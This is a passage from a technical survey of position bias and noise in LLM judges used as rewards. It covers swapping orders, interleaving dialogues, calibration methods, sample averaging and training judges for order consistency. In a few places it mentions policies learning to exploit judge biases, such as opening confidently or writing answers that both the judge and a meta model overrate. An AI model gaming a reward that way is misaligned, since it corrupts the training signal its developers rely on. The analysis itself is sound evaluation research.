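| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

If the judge returns only a winner, drawn at random with these probabilities, averaging the two orders removes the bias but can't restore the information lost to a strong slot effect, which is most of the information in each pair. At b = 3, the two orders disagree 90% of the time, X wins both 7% of the time, and Y wins both 3%. With no slot effect, two calls disagree 47% of the time, X wins both 39%, and Y wins both 14%.

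Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers d exactly, because the average of d + b and d − b is d. In the last row, the log-odds are 3.5 and −2.5, which average to 0.5, giving the correct probability of 0.62. This works only if the judge's extreme probabilities are accurate. Changing 0.999 to 0.9999 hardly affects an average of probabilities but adds 2.3 to the log-odds. It also doesn't work with a bare verdict, which is equivalent to a probability of 0 or 1 and so has infinite log-odds.

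The choice matters less when the slot effect is moderate. At b = 1, averaging probabilities shrinks all small gaps by about a fifth, and GRPO largely undoes a uniform shrinkage when it divides by the group's standard deviation. At b = 3, the shrinkage is uneven. A gap of 0.5 falls to 0.09 (18% of its original size), while a gap of 2 falls to 0.54 (27%).

### Where cancellation fails

The algebra depends on each answer getting the same bonus when it is in the first slot, which a capped scale can prevent. Suppose two answers deserve 9.8 and 9.0 on a scale that ends at 10, and the first slot again adds a bonus of 1.

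| Order | Score of the better answer | Score of the worse answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer first | 10 (would be 10.8) | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Worse answer first | 9.8 | 10 | −0.2 |
| Average | 9.9 | 9.5 | 0.4 |

The averaged gap is 0.4 instead of 0.8, because the better answer has room for only 0.2 points of its bonus. The better answer still wins, since a cap alone can't give a higher true score a lower average. But the cap distorts the gaps between answers in a group. A third answer that deserves 8.0 would average 8.5, one point below the second answer, which is the correct gap. The policy would receive too little credit for improving from 9.0 to 9.8 compared with improving from 8.0 to 9.0. This matters more late in training, when many scores are near the top of the scale.

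A bonus that depends on what the answers say can reverse the winner. If X earns a bonus of b_X in the first slot and Y earns b_Y, the average gap is

$$\frac{(d + b_X) + (d - b_Y)}{2} = d + \frac{b_X - b_Y}{2}.$$

Averaging over both orders can still pick the worse answer when the bonus for appearing first depends on how the answer opens. Suppose a judge favors confident openings, but mainly in the answer shown first. Answer X is better than answer Y by 0.5 points, but it opens cautiously and gains only 0.2 points from being first. Y opens confidently and gains 1.6. X's score minus Y's is then 0.7 with X first and −1.1 with Y first. The average is −0.2, so Y wins, and the policy can learn to open confidently.

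The two scores can't reveal this error, because a judge with a constant bonus of 0.9 would produce the same gaps if Y really were better by 0.2. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the similar point that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for its presentation, such as its length. Separating them requires an assumption, some trusted labels or control over how the answers are presented. A constant slot effect is easier to isolate because software can move an answer to the other slot without changing its text.

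### Interleaving long dialogues

Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHEPASS*, concluded that swapping the order was not enough for long texts. They had 12 language models act as therapists in sessions of 40 to 50 turns with simulated clients, and DeepSeek-R1 compared the sessions in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. The session in the first slot still won 56.8% of the comparisons, and the one in the second slot won 37.5%.

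Their remedy is to cut both sessions into stages and alternate them. The judge reads stage 1 from model A, stage 1 from model B, stage 2 from B, then stage 2 from A. If each session has five stages and the pattern continues, A's stages have an average position of 5.4 and B's have an average of 5.6, compared with 3 and 8 when the judge reads one whole session after the other. With interleaving, the sessions in the two slots won 47.4% and 46.0% of the comparisons.

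The first two figures show that the verdict depended on the order for at least 19% of the pairs, since a pair with a stable verdict adds equally to both slots. Interleaving lowers that minimum to 1.4%, although there could be more conflicts if a preference for the first slot in some pairs cancels out a preference for the second in others. The figures don't show that swapping failed, because swapping can't change how often each slot wins. If two models are equally good and the judge always picks the first slot, that slot wins every comparison, but each model correctly wins half of them after both orders.

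Chen and colleagues used interleaving in addition to the swap, so it supplements order averaging and may leave fewer comparisons whose two verdicts cancel out. Interleaving suits dialogues that pass through the same stages, but not essays with different structures, which have no matching parts to alternate.

### Estimating the order effect

Subtracting an estimated bias is attractive because most pairs then need only one call. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, do this without human labels, but they need access to the probabilities that the judge assigns to the labels A and B. They give the judge three versions of each pair in an estimation set:

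1. Answer 1 comes first with label A, and answer 2 comes second with label B.
2. Answer 2 comes first with label B, and answer 1 comes second with label A.
3. Answer 2 comes first with label A, and answer 1 comes second with label B.

Varying the labels matters because a judge can prefer a response for its label as well as its position. In the MT-Bench paper, renaming the two assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency from 23.8% to 56.2%, which suggests that much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

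Let s₀, s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities of label A in the three versions. For an unbiased judge, s₀ equals s₁, because A marks answer 1 in both, and s₀ + s₂ equals 1, because A marks answer 2 in the third. CalibraEval searches for an increasing function g that brings the corrected probabilities as close as possible to these conditions, by minimising the sum over pairs of

$$[g(s_0)+g(s_2)-1]^2 + [g(s_0)-g(s_1)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(s_0)-g(s_2)]^2 .$$

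The last term, with λ set to 0.5, rewards decisive verdicts. Without it, a function that always returned one half would satisfy both conditions. The method then applies g to new pairs, each judged once.

The table gives results for four of the six judges. Kappa measures agreement between the arrangements and is averaged over three benchmarks. Accuracy is for RewardBench.

| Judge | Kappa before | Kappa after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
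|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.31 | 0.39 | 65.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 0.46 | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-72B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 87.2% | 88.1% |

GPT-4o was already consistent and barely changed. Telling the judge to ignore order and labels, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends, lowered average kappa for five of the six judges.

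These results used every test pair for estimation, which takes three calls per pair, more than order averaging. Using only 10% of the pairs preserved over 85% of the improvement for ChatGPT and would reduce the average to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 calls per pair. Li and colleagues did not use order averaging as a baseline, so the version with fewer calls may be less accurate than order averaging.

The correction reduces a judge's average bias towards one slot much more than it reduces conflicts on individual pairs. On RewardBench, a measure of the imbalance between ChatGPT's two labels fell from 16.8 to 5.5, but kappa rose only from 0.20 to 0.32. A single function g makes the same correction to every pair with the same initial probability, even if the judge favoured the first slot in one pair and the second slot in another.

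The DIAL method estimates a single slot effect b for each judge, together with a quality score for each item that it compares. One way to find b is to judge some pairs in both orders. A loop of comparisons can also work, even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose item 1 comes first against 2, 2 comes first against 3, and 3 comes first against 1. The log-odds that the first item wins add up to

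$$(s_1 - s_2 + b) + (s_2 - s_3 + b) + (s_3 - s_1 + b) = 3b,$$

so the quality scores cancel and only the slot effect remains. A common training design has no such loop. If every answer meets the same reference, and the reference always comes second, the data can't distinguish a bonus for the first slot from a weak reference.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders on three benchmarks. In a test of the five judges most sensitive to order, they kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons. The DIAL method, which also uses a small number of human comparisons, still predicted other human preferences about as well as it had with all of them, while a method that ignored both order and judge identity did much worse. The result suggests a few swapped pairs can be enough to estimate a judge's average slot effect.

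A further test simulated slot effects that varied from pair to pair, while DIAL assumed one constant per judge. As the standard deviation of this variation rose from 0 to 1 in log-odds, the typical error in the estimated average slot effect rose from 0.04 to 0.11, and the rank correlation between the estimated and true quality scores fell from about 0.97 to 0.93. The loss is modest, but the items were ten simulated models that took part in thousands of comparisons. An answer in a training group takes part in only a few, so variation between pairs has less chance to average out.

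Real judges differ in the size and consistency of their slot bias. *BayesJudge* estimated slot effects of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative number favours the second slot. Subtracting the estimated effect suits Haiku, which nearly always leaned the same way. GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot on 27, so a correction that helps the 273 makes the bias on the 27 worse. For DeepSeek, the correction would be close to zero and leave most of its conflicts in place. Order averaging handles all of these cases if the two answers in each pair would earn the same bonus, because the bonus then cancels within each pair, even if its value b differs between pairs.

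### More than two answers

When a judge scores a whole list, each position can add its own bonus to an answer's score. Averaging over every possible order would cancel these bonuses, but n answers have n! orders, which is 24 for four answers and about 21 trillion for 16.

Cyclic shifts need only n orders. Each new order moves the first answer to the end, so four answers give ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every answer appears once in every slot. If slot k adds a bonus of bₖ, each answer's average score rises by the same amount,

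$$\frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n}{n},$$

which disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group mean. For 16 answers, this takes 16 calls, each with all 16 answers in the prompt.

Cyclic shifts put each answer in every slot equally often, but they don't balance which answer comes before which. A comes before B in three of the four orders above, so if A is excellent and the judge contrasts each answer with the one before, this could repeatedly lower B's score. Adding the shifts of the reversed list, DCBA, CBAD, BADC and ADCB, puts A before B in four of the eight orders. This doubles the number of calls to 2n, and the slot bonuses still don't cancel if the scale has a cap or a slot's bonus depends on the answer.

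Exact balance may not be necessary. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues used these 2n orders for the score descriptions in a rubric and compared them with an equal number of random orders and with repeats of one fixed order. The balanced orders correlated better with human ratings than the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and were never clearly worse. But they were indistinguishable from random orders in 10 of the 12, and the largest difference in correlation was 0.015. The same held when they rearranged the criteria in prompts that asked for several scores. They did not test lists of competing answers, where each answer's neighbours may matter more, but their results suggest trying a few random orders before running a complete set of shifts.

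## Combining several judge samples

Judging a pair in both orders cancels any constant bonus a response gets from its position, but verdicts still vary randomly between repeated calls. More calls can average out this noise, though how much they help depends on what changes between calls and how the software combines the verdicts.

### Evidence first, then an average

Wang and colleagues introduced multiple evidence calibration in 2023, together with balanced position calibration. The usual judge template at the time asked for two scores and then an explanation. A language model writes in order, so an explanation that follows the scores can't influence them. The new template asks for the explanation, which Wang and colleagues call evidence, before the scores. The method samples the judge k times at temperature 1 to get different evidence each time, then averages the scores.

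Combined with a swap, this gives each answer 2k scores. If S is an answer's score in the first slot and S′ its score in the second, its final score is

$$\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S^{\,i} + S'^{\,i}\right).$$

With k = 3, an answer that scores 8, 9 and 8 in the first slot and 7, 6 and 7 in the second gets 45/6, or 7.5.

Wang and colleagues tested this on their 80 pairs of answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B. The table shows how often each judge matched the majority label (win, tie or loss) from three of the researchers, and what the whole test cost.

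| Method | GPT-4 | Cost | ChatGPT | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, one call | 52.7% | $2.00 | 44.4% | $0.10 |
| Evidence first, one call | 56.5% | $2.00 | 52.6% | $0.10 |
| Evidence first, three samples in one order | 58.7% | $3.19 | 53.2% | $0.17 |
| Evidence first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | $6.38 | 55.6% | $0.34 |
| Evidence first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 | 58.7% | $0.34 |

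Splitting six samples evenly between the two orders gave better results without using more compute. With slot bonus b and repeat noise s² as before, the mean squared error is b² + s²/6 for six samples in one order and s²/6 for three in each order.

The experiment is too small to measure the benefit precisely. With 80 questions, GPT-4's gain of 1.6 points from the split is about one question, and ChatGPT's gain of 3.1 points is two or three. ChatGPT gained far more, 8.2 points, from writing its evidence first, which required no extra samples. That order may not be best for a reward, though, because Zhang and colleagues found that policies were often better when trained with judges that gave their verdict first.

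### Repeating one prompt or varying it

Swapping the order of two answers in the prompt produces equal and opposite errors, which cancel when the judge's scores are averaged. Rewording the template or rearranging its rubric produces errors that don't cancel exactly, but averaging scores over several versions still reduces them.

Suppose the score that a judge gives an answer is its true quality plus two errors. One comes from the prompt and is the same every time the judge reads that prompt. It has a variance of 0.6 across prompts. The other is repeat noise, which changes with every call and has a variance of 0.4. A single call then has an error variance of 1. If the judge reads m versions of the prompt r times each, and all the errors are independent, the variance of the average is

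$$\frac{0.6}{m} + \frac{0.4}{m\,r}.$$

Repeats raise r, which reduces only the second term, while new prompts raise m, which reduces both. The table shows the results for one call and for four ways to allocate eight calls. It also gives the chance that an answer one standard deviation above its group's average gets a positive advantage, for a group of eight answers whose true quality has a variance of 1.

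| Prompts | Calls per prompt | Error variance | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.999 |

The variance stays above 0.6 no matter how many times the judge scores the same prompt, but two calls with different prompts reduce it to 0.5. The split between 0.6 and 0.4 is only an example, and a judge with little template sensitivity would gain almost as much from repeating one prompt as from using different ones. But the pattern agrees with the rubric experiment by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, in which three different rubric orders helped far more than ten repeats of one order.

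The judge should grade every answer in a group with the same set of prompts. If a prompt's wording makes the judge stricter overall, subtracting the group mean removes that effect only when the judge used the wording for the whole group. Choosing a random wording for each answer would therefore turn a harmless shift into noise. Varying the wording also doesn't remove a bias the judge shows under every wording, such as a preference for markdown.

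Repeating one prompt costs less than using the same number of different prompts. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked for eight completions in one request, so they paid for the prompt once and for the judge's text eight times. This cost 5 times as much as a single completion. Eight different prompts would cost about 8 times as much, unless the service discounts text that the prompts share. In the example above, though, five different prompts would cost the same as eight repeats and leave a variance of 0.2, compared with 0.65 for the repeats.

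### When a majority vote helps

A judge that names a winner gives votes instead of scores. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

and the majority of five with probability

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2 .$$

Voting makes the final verdict more likely to be the one the judge gives most often, whether or not that verdict is correct. If a judge is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises to 78% with three votes and 84% with five, but if it is right 45% of the time, accuracy falls to 43% and then 41%.

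This matters even for a judge whose average accuracy is well above one half, because the average can hide pairs on which the judge is usually wrong. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on 60% of the pairs, and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%. Three votes raise this to only 72%, and eleven bring it back to 70%. With very many votes it approaches 60%, because the judge gets nearly all of the easier pairs right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong. In training, the policy would then get the wrong signal on the harder pairs almost every time, whereas single calls would be right 40% of the time.

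Using different models as voters makes it less likely that they all share a mistake, but it can also bring in worse judges. *EvoLM* (2026), which trains a language model along with the rubrics that grade it, compared one judge with five ways of combining a panel of five small models. Policies trained with the panel scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, while the policy trained with the single judge scored 69.3%. Qwen3-1.7B, a member of the panel, graded the finished policies, so a stronger grader might have ranked them differently. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, also found that a plain average of several judges' scores did not beat the best single judge. Their combination beat every individual judge once they gave confident judges more weight and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

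### Fifty calls on the same pair

Abel Yagubyan measured how quickly a majority settles in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which used 29 questions with two good answers each. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The study defines a pair's flip rate as

$$1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{50},$$

the share of calls that did not return the most common verdict. This differs from the chance that two calls disagree. If 20% of the calls go against the majority and there are no ties, two random calls disagree 32% of the time.

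The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Most pairs were stable, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29. The highest was 56%, which is possible because ties count as a third verdict. Yagubyan shuffled the answer order between calls, so these figures combine repeat noise with position bias. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

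Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 calls and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Questions | Average flip rate | Calls for a 90% match | Calls for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 13.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with flip rates under 10% | 2.9% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with flip rates of 10% or more | 23.6% | 15 | more than 50 |

A single call matched 86.6% of the time. If every unstable question had a flip rate of 23.6% and no ties, five calls would be enough for a 91% match. The actual number is 15 because some of these pairs are close to an even split, so additional calls do little to stabilize their majority. Giving every pair 11 calls would therefore waste most of them on pairs that needed one or three, and would still leave the closest pairs undecided.

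A match means agreement with the judge's own majority answer, so these numbers measure stability, not accuracy. A judge that consistently gives the same wrong answer needs only one call to match its majority. The sample is also small, and both judges come from one provider.

More votes under one template can't remove the effect of its wording. To test for that effect, Yagubyan wrote a second template with the same meaning and ran each template 20 times on ten of the questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these changes could be chance, because when a judge is evenly split between two answers, another 20 votes can easily give a different majority.

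Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer on its own, 50 times, from 1 to 10. An answer's scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.60, while the average scores of the two answers to a question differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If two answers truly differ by 0.3 points and the errors are normally distributed, comparing one score for each ranks them correctly 64% of the time, and comparing the average of eight scores for each does so 84% of the time.

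### What a vote discards

A majority vote discards the margin between passes and fails. Suppose a judge would pass four answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. With enough calls, a majority vote gives them rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO treats the first three as equally good. Averaging the pass/fail verdicts instead gives rewards close to the probabilities, with advantages of about 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. If the judge's uncertainty is related to answer quality, averaging keeps that information in the reward used to train the policy.

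Averaging scores also breaks ties. Lail and Markham tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a judge must give one correct answer a higher score than three others. The judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and any tie for the top score counted as a mistake. The table compares one sample with the average of eight for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cost is relative to one sample from the largest model.

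| Judge | Accuracy with one sample | Accuracy with eight | Cost of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Three samples gave about 70% of the gain. Smaller models gained more, so eight samples from the mini model did better than one from the full model and cost only slightly more. Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, reached 84.8% with eight samples at a cost of 1.3, ahead of both large models tested.

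Much of the gain may come from breaking ties. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of the questions with one sample and on 4.5% with eight. If every single-sample tie had been between the correct answer and one rival, breaking them at random would have raised accuracy to 71.7 + 10.2 = 81.9%, about what eight samples achieved. The true figure must be lower, since some ties didn't include the correct answer or involved more than two answers. The benchmark counts a tie as an error, like a wrong ranking, but in training two tied answers get the same advantage. Eight samples therefore probably improve a reward by less than these accuracy figures suggest.

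Lail and Markham also found that combining samples raised accuracy at temperature 0, from 72.5% to 77.1%, because repeated calls still returned different scores. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for the type of question, such as valid reasoning for mathematics, raised GPT-5.4's single-sample accuracy to 74.7% at almost no cost. Using both the added sentence and eight samples raised it to 83.6%. All of these runs had the models' built-in reasoning switched off, and scores from a judge that reasons at length may have less noise to remove.

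### Reading the average from token probabilities

When a judge is about to write a score, it has already computed a probability for every possible score. Software with access to these probabilities can calculate the expected score,

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sum_{s} s\,P(s),$$

from a single call. This is the value that the average of many samples would approach if the judge wrote nothing before its score. It has no sampling noise, and it can separate answers whose most likely scores are the same.

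*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example with two short stories. The judge's most likely score for each is 5 out of 5, but the expected scores are 3.84 and 3.31. Comparing the most likely scores gives a tie, while comparing the expected scores picks the first story.

They compared the two methods for four judges on pairs with a known better answer, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives their results for pointwise scoring from 1 to 9 on RewardBench. A tie earned half a point.

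| Judge | Reasoning, most likely score | Reasoning, expected score | No reasoning, most likely score | No reasoning, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Ties explain nearly all of the difference. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected score chose the better answer 69% of the time. A tie counts as 50%, so breaking these ties should add 0.35 × 19, or 6.7 points, close to the 7.1 in the table. Using a finer scale instead did not reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs when the judges scored from 1 to 99, up from 17%.

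The advantage shrinks when the judge reasons first. By the time it reaches the score, its own explanation has largely decided the matter, so the probabilities bunch around one number. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Let R be the reasoning that the judge happens to write. The variance of a sampled score then splits into two parts:

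$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid R)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid R]\big).$$

Reading the probabilities removes the first part, the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written its reasoning. The second part arises because the judge's reasoning varies between runs, and only more runs can reduce it. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test averages over many reasoning runs, so their results don't show that reasoning is harmful when a developer can take several samples. They also tried only one reasoning prompt per setting.

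Using the judge's probabilities also helps with position bias. When Llama-3.1-8B chose between A, B and a tie after reasoning, combining the verdicts from the two answer orders gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. If the two verdicts conflict, they cancel out, but the averaged probabilities still favour the answer with the stronger support.

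The same idea works for yes-or-no criteria. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each verdict in the weighted rubric score with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". A criterion that an answer meets with probability 0.95 then adds 0.90 times its weight, and one that it meets with probability 0.55 adds 0.10 times its weight. The table shows how this affected the ranking of pairs that the judge had ranked correctly, tied or ranked wrongly with plain verdicts.

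| Benchmark | Correct pairs that stayed correct | Ties that became correct | Wrong pairs that became correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBench | 305 of 312 | 98 of 140 | 5 of 36 |
| IFBench | 234 of 255 | 68 of 115 | 13 of 74 |

On InfoBench, this gives 408 correct pairs, compared with 382 for plain verdicts with ties broken at random. On IFBench, it gives 315, compared with an expected 312.5. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the judge's confidence carries information about quality. Their InfoBench results support this, but on IFBench the probabilities did barely better than random tie-breaking.

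When token probabilities are available, a single call without reasoning gives the expected score for its prompt. Repeating that call would return almost the same number, so it is better to use further calls to try other orders and wordings. However, not every provider reveals token probabilities, and the ones needed may be unavailable for a closed model.

### Filtering the samples

A plain average gives a careless evaluation as much weight as a careful one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a second model to distinguish the two. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, is built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2. It reads a question with all its answers, writes its own judging principles, critiques the answers by them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The software repeats this k times, shuffling the answers before each run, and sums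 each answer's scores, which gives the same ranking as averaging them.

The samples differ by more than random variation because each one presents the answers in a new order and may also use new criteria. This makes the procedure closer to using several prompts than to running one prompt repeatedly. A second model, called a meta reward model, then rates each sample. It was trained on examples in which the judge had either picked the best answer or failed to. The software adds up the scores from only the highest-rated half of the samples.

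The table shows the average result over four judge benchmarks. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary LLM judge from the same base model.

| Method | One call, temperature 0 | One sample, temperature 0.5 | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLM judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with the meta model | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

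Liu and colleagues find that 32 samples score 3.1 points higher than one sample at temperature 0.5. But a developer limited to one call would run it at temperature 0, and compared with that, eight plain samples add 0.7 points and 32 add 1.1. The ordinary judge's eight votes scored slightly lower than its single call at temperature 0, though weighting them by token probabilities raised its score to 68.1.

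Filtering samples with the meta model helped more than quadrupling their number. With eight samples, filtering added 1.4 points, whereas going from 8 to 32 samples without filtering added 0.4. Using only the top-rated sample out of 32 scored 71.5, higher than summing all 32. Keeping the best 8 scored 72.7 and keeping the best 16 scored 72.8, so the exact cutoff made little difference.

These results come from benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues leave to future work the use of DeepSeek-GRM as a reward during reinforcement learning. A policy in training might learn to write answers that both the judge and the meta model overrate, and filtering by the meta model's ratings would not catch them.

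### Averages inside the training loop

RUBRIC-ARROW uses repeated samples while training the judge. The training data are pairs in which people preferred one answer, but the judge scores answers one at a time, so there is no human label for what any single score should be. For each pair, the judge evaluates both answers n times. Jiang and colleagues reward the judge for each evaluation of the preferred answer that scores it above the rejected answer's average, and for each evaluation of the rejected answer that scores it below the preferred answer's average. They call this opposite-side averaging.

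Let Δ be the preferred answer's average lead in the judge's scores, and let each score have independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ². The difference between one score and an average of n has variance σ² + σ²/n, so the comparison agrees with the human preference with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right).$$

If Δ equals σ, the probability of ranking the two answers correctly is 76% for n = 1 and 81% for n = 4. It cannot exceed 84%, because one side of the comparison is always a single noisy score. That score must stay separate when training the judge, since each evaluation receives its own reward. A developer who only wants to rank two answers can average n scores for each. The variance of the difference is then 2σ²/n, and four samples of each answer give the right order 92% of the time.

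As with majority votes, a larger n makes agreement with the human label less likely if the judge on average prefers the answer that people rejected, because Δ is then negative.

A majority vote over five runs of the finished judge also raised RUBRIC-ARROW's average of ten benchmark scores from 73.1 to 75.6. The model that writes its rubrics runs at temperature 0, so the five votes probably relied on much the same criteria, and a fault in those criteria would affect every vote.

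*SERL* (Ou, Zheng et al., 2025) combines repeated sampling with swapping to train a policy that acts as its own judge. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a question, which makes six pairs. It then judges each pair K = 4 times, twice in each order, for 24 judge calls per question. An answer's reward depends on how many of these comparisons it wins. To keep answers from growing longer, the method counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives shorter winners more credit.

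The model also earns a reward for its judging. Each verdict earns +1 if its winner ranks above its loser in the overall ranking, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they are tied. Because this rewards agreement with the model's own majority, it could reinforce a mistake that most verdicts share. Swapping the order of the answers in half of the comparisons protects against one such mistake, which is favoring the same slot every time. Without swapping, a judge that always picked the second slot would rank the answers in sampling order, and every verdict would earn +1. With swapping, the same judge's verdicts on each pair split two to two, so all four answers are tied and the judge earns 0.

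Ou and colleagues tested this by removing only the swap, and the judge developed a preference for the second slot during training. They then compared the resulting policy with the full method's policy, using GPT-4o to judge 300 summaries and 300 stories in both orders.

| Task | Wins without swapping | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 38 | 179 | 83 |
| Stories | 22 | 248 | 30 |

The difference is clear for summaries, but for stories it could easily be chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general questions, the length-adjusted win rate was 52.4% before training, 54.0% after training without swapping and 59.9% with the full method. So most of this improvement depended on the swap, which required no extra judge calls. Swapping may help less with a fixed judge, because a policy that trains its own judge can amplify a small slot preference.

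## Training judges to ignore order

Order averaging doubles the number of judge calls throughout policy training. A developer who can change the judge's weights can instead train the judge until its verdict no longer depends on the order of the responses, then call it once per pair. Some methods only vary the response order in the training examples, while others reward the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders.

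### Both orders in the training data

The simplest method is to train the judge on every labelled pair in both orders, as NVIDIA did with the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano. The better answer then comes first exactly half of the time, so the judge gets no extra reward for favouring one position. NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO and reduced its reward in proportion to the distance between its scores and the labelled ones.

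A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better loses no accuracy by always picking the first. It is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 50%. If it instead chooses by something in the text, such as length, it is right in both orders on some pairs and wrong in both on others, which also averages 50% when length is unrelated to quality. A reward for accuracy alone therefore does little to reduce slot bias in close pairs, where the bias changes the most verdicts.

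### A penalty when scores fail to reverse

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, added a direct penalty for order-dependent scores. Their judge, built at ByteDance, gives the probability that one answer is better than another. If it gives 0.8 to "X is better than Y", it should give 0.2 to "Y is better than X" when the answers are swapped. The penalty is the squared deviation from this symmetry, averaged over a batch that contains both orders of each pair.

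Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Nanbeige 4.1-3B*, the report on a small general-purpose model, applied the same idea to score differences. Let d again be X's lead in quality and b the bonus for the first slot. The first answer's score minus the second's is d + b with X first and −d + b with Y first. Without bias, each would be the negative of the other, so the penalty is

$$\big[(d+b) - (d-b)\big]^2 = 4b^2 .$$

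The quality difference between the two answers cancels out of the penalty, so a judge that scores all answers equally isn't penalized, nor is one that always prefers the worse answer. Training therefore also needs an ordinary loss for wrong verdicts. Xu, Zuo and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.1 to let the judge treat the two positions somewhat differently.

Neither team reports a judge trained without the penalty, so its separate effect is unknown. Even with the penalty, averaging both orders improved accuracy on test data similar to the training data. There, the ByteDance judge was right 68.3% of the time in one order, 68.4% in the other and 69.5% when Xu, Zuo and colleagues averaged the two probabilities. On unfamiliar prompts, it was right 74.4% of the time in one order and 70.5% in the other, and averaging gave 74.4%. Xu, Zuo and colleagues still average both orders when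 the judge supplies rewards.

### Credit only for being right twice

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a judge for giving consistent verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. In the strictest version, the reward is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, and 0 otherwise. The judges were Llama models trained with GRPO on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers. For chat questions, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the question. For mathematics, the worse answer had the wrong result.

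This means the two habits described above no longer earn the same reward. A judge that always picks the first slot earns nothing, while one that guesses from the text earns the reward whenever it guesses right.

The table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs from tasks with checkable answers, and on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench.

| Training | PPE: verdict changed | PPE: right in both orders | JudgeBench: verdict changed | JudgeBench: right in both orders |
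|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 32.3% |
| Each pair in one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
| Each pair in both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| Both orders, credit only if right twice | 28.7% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 45.4% |

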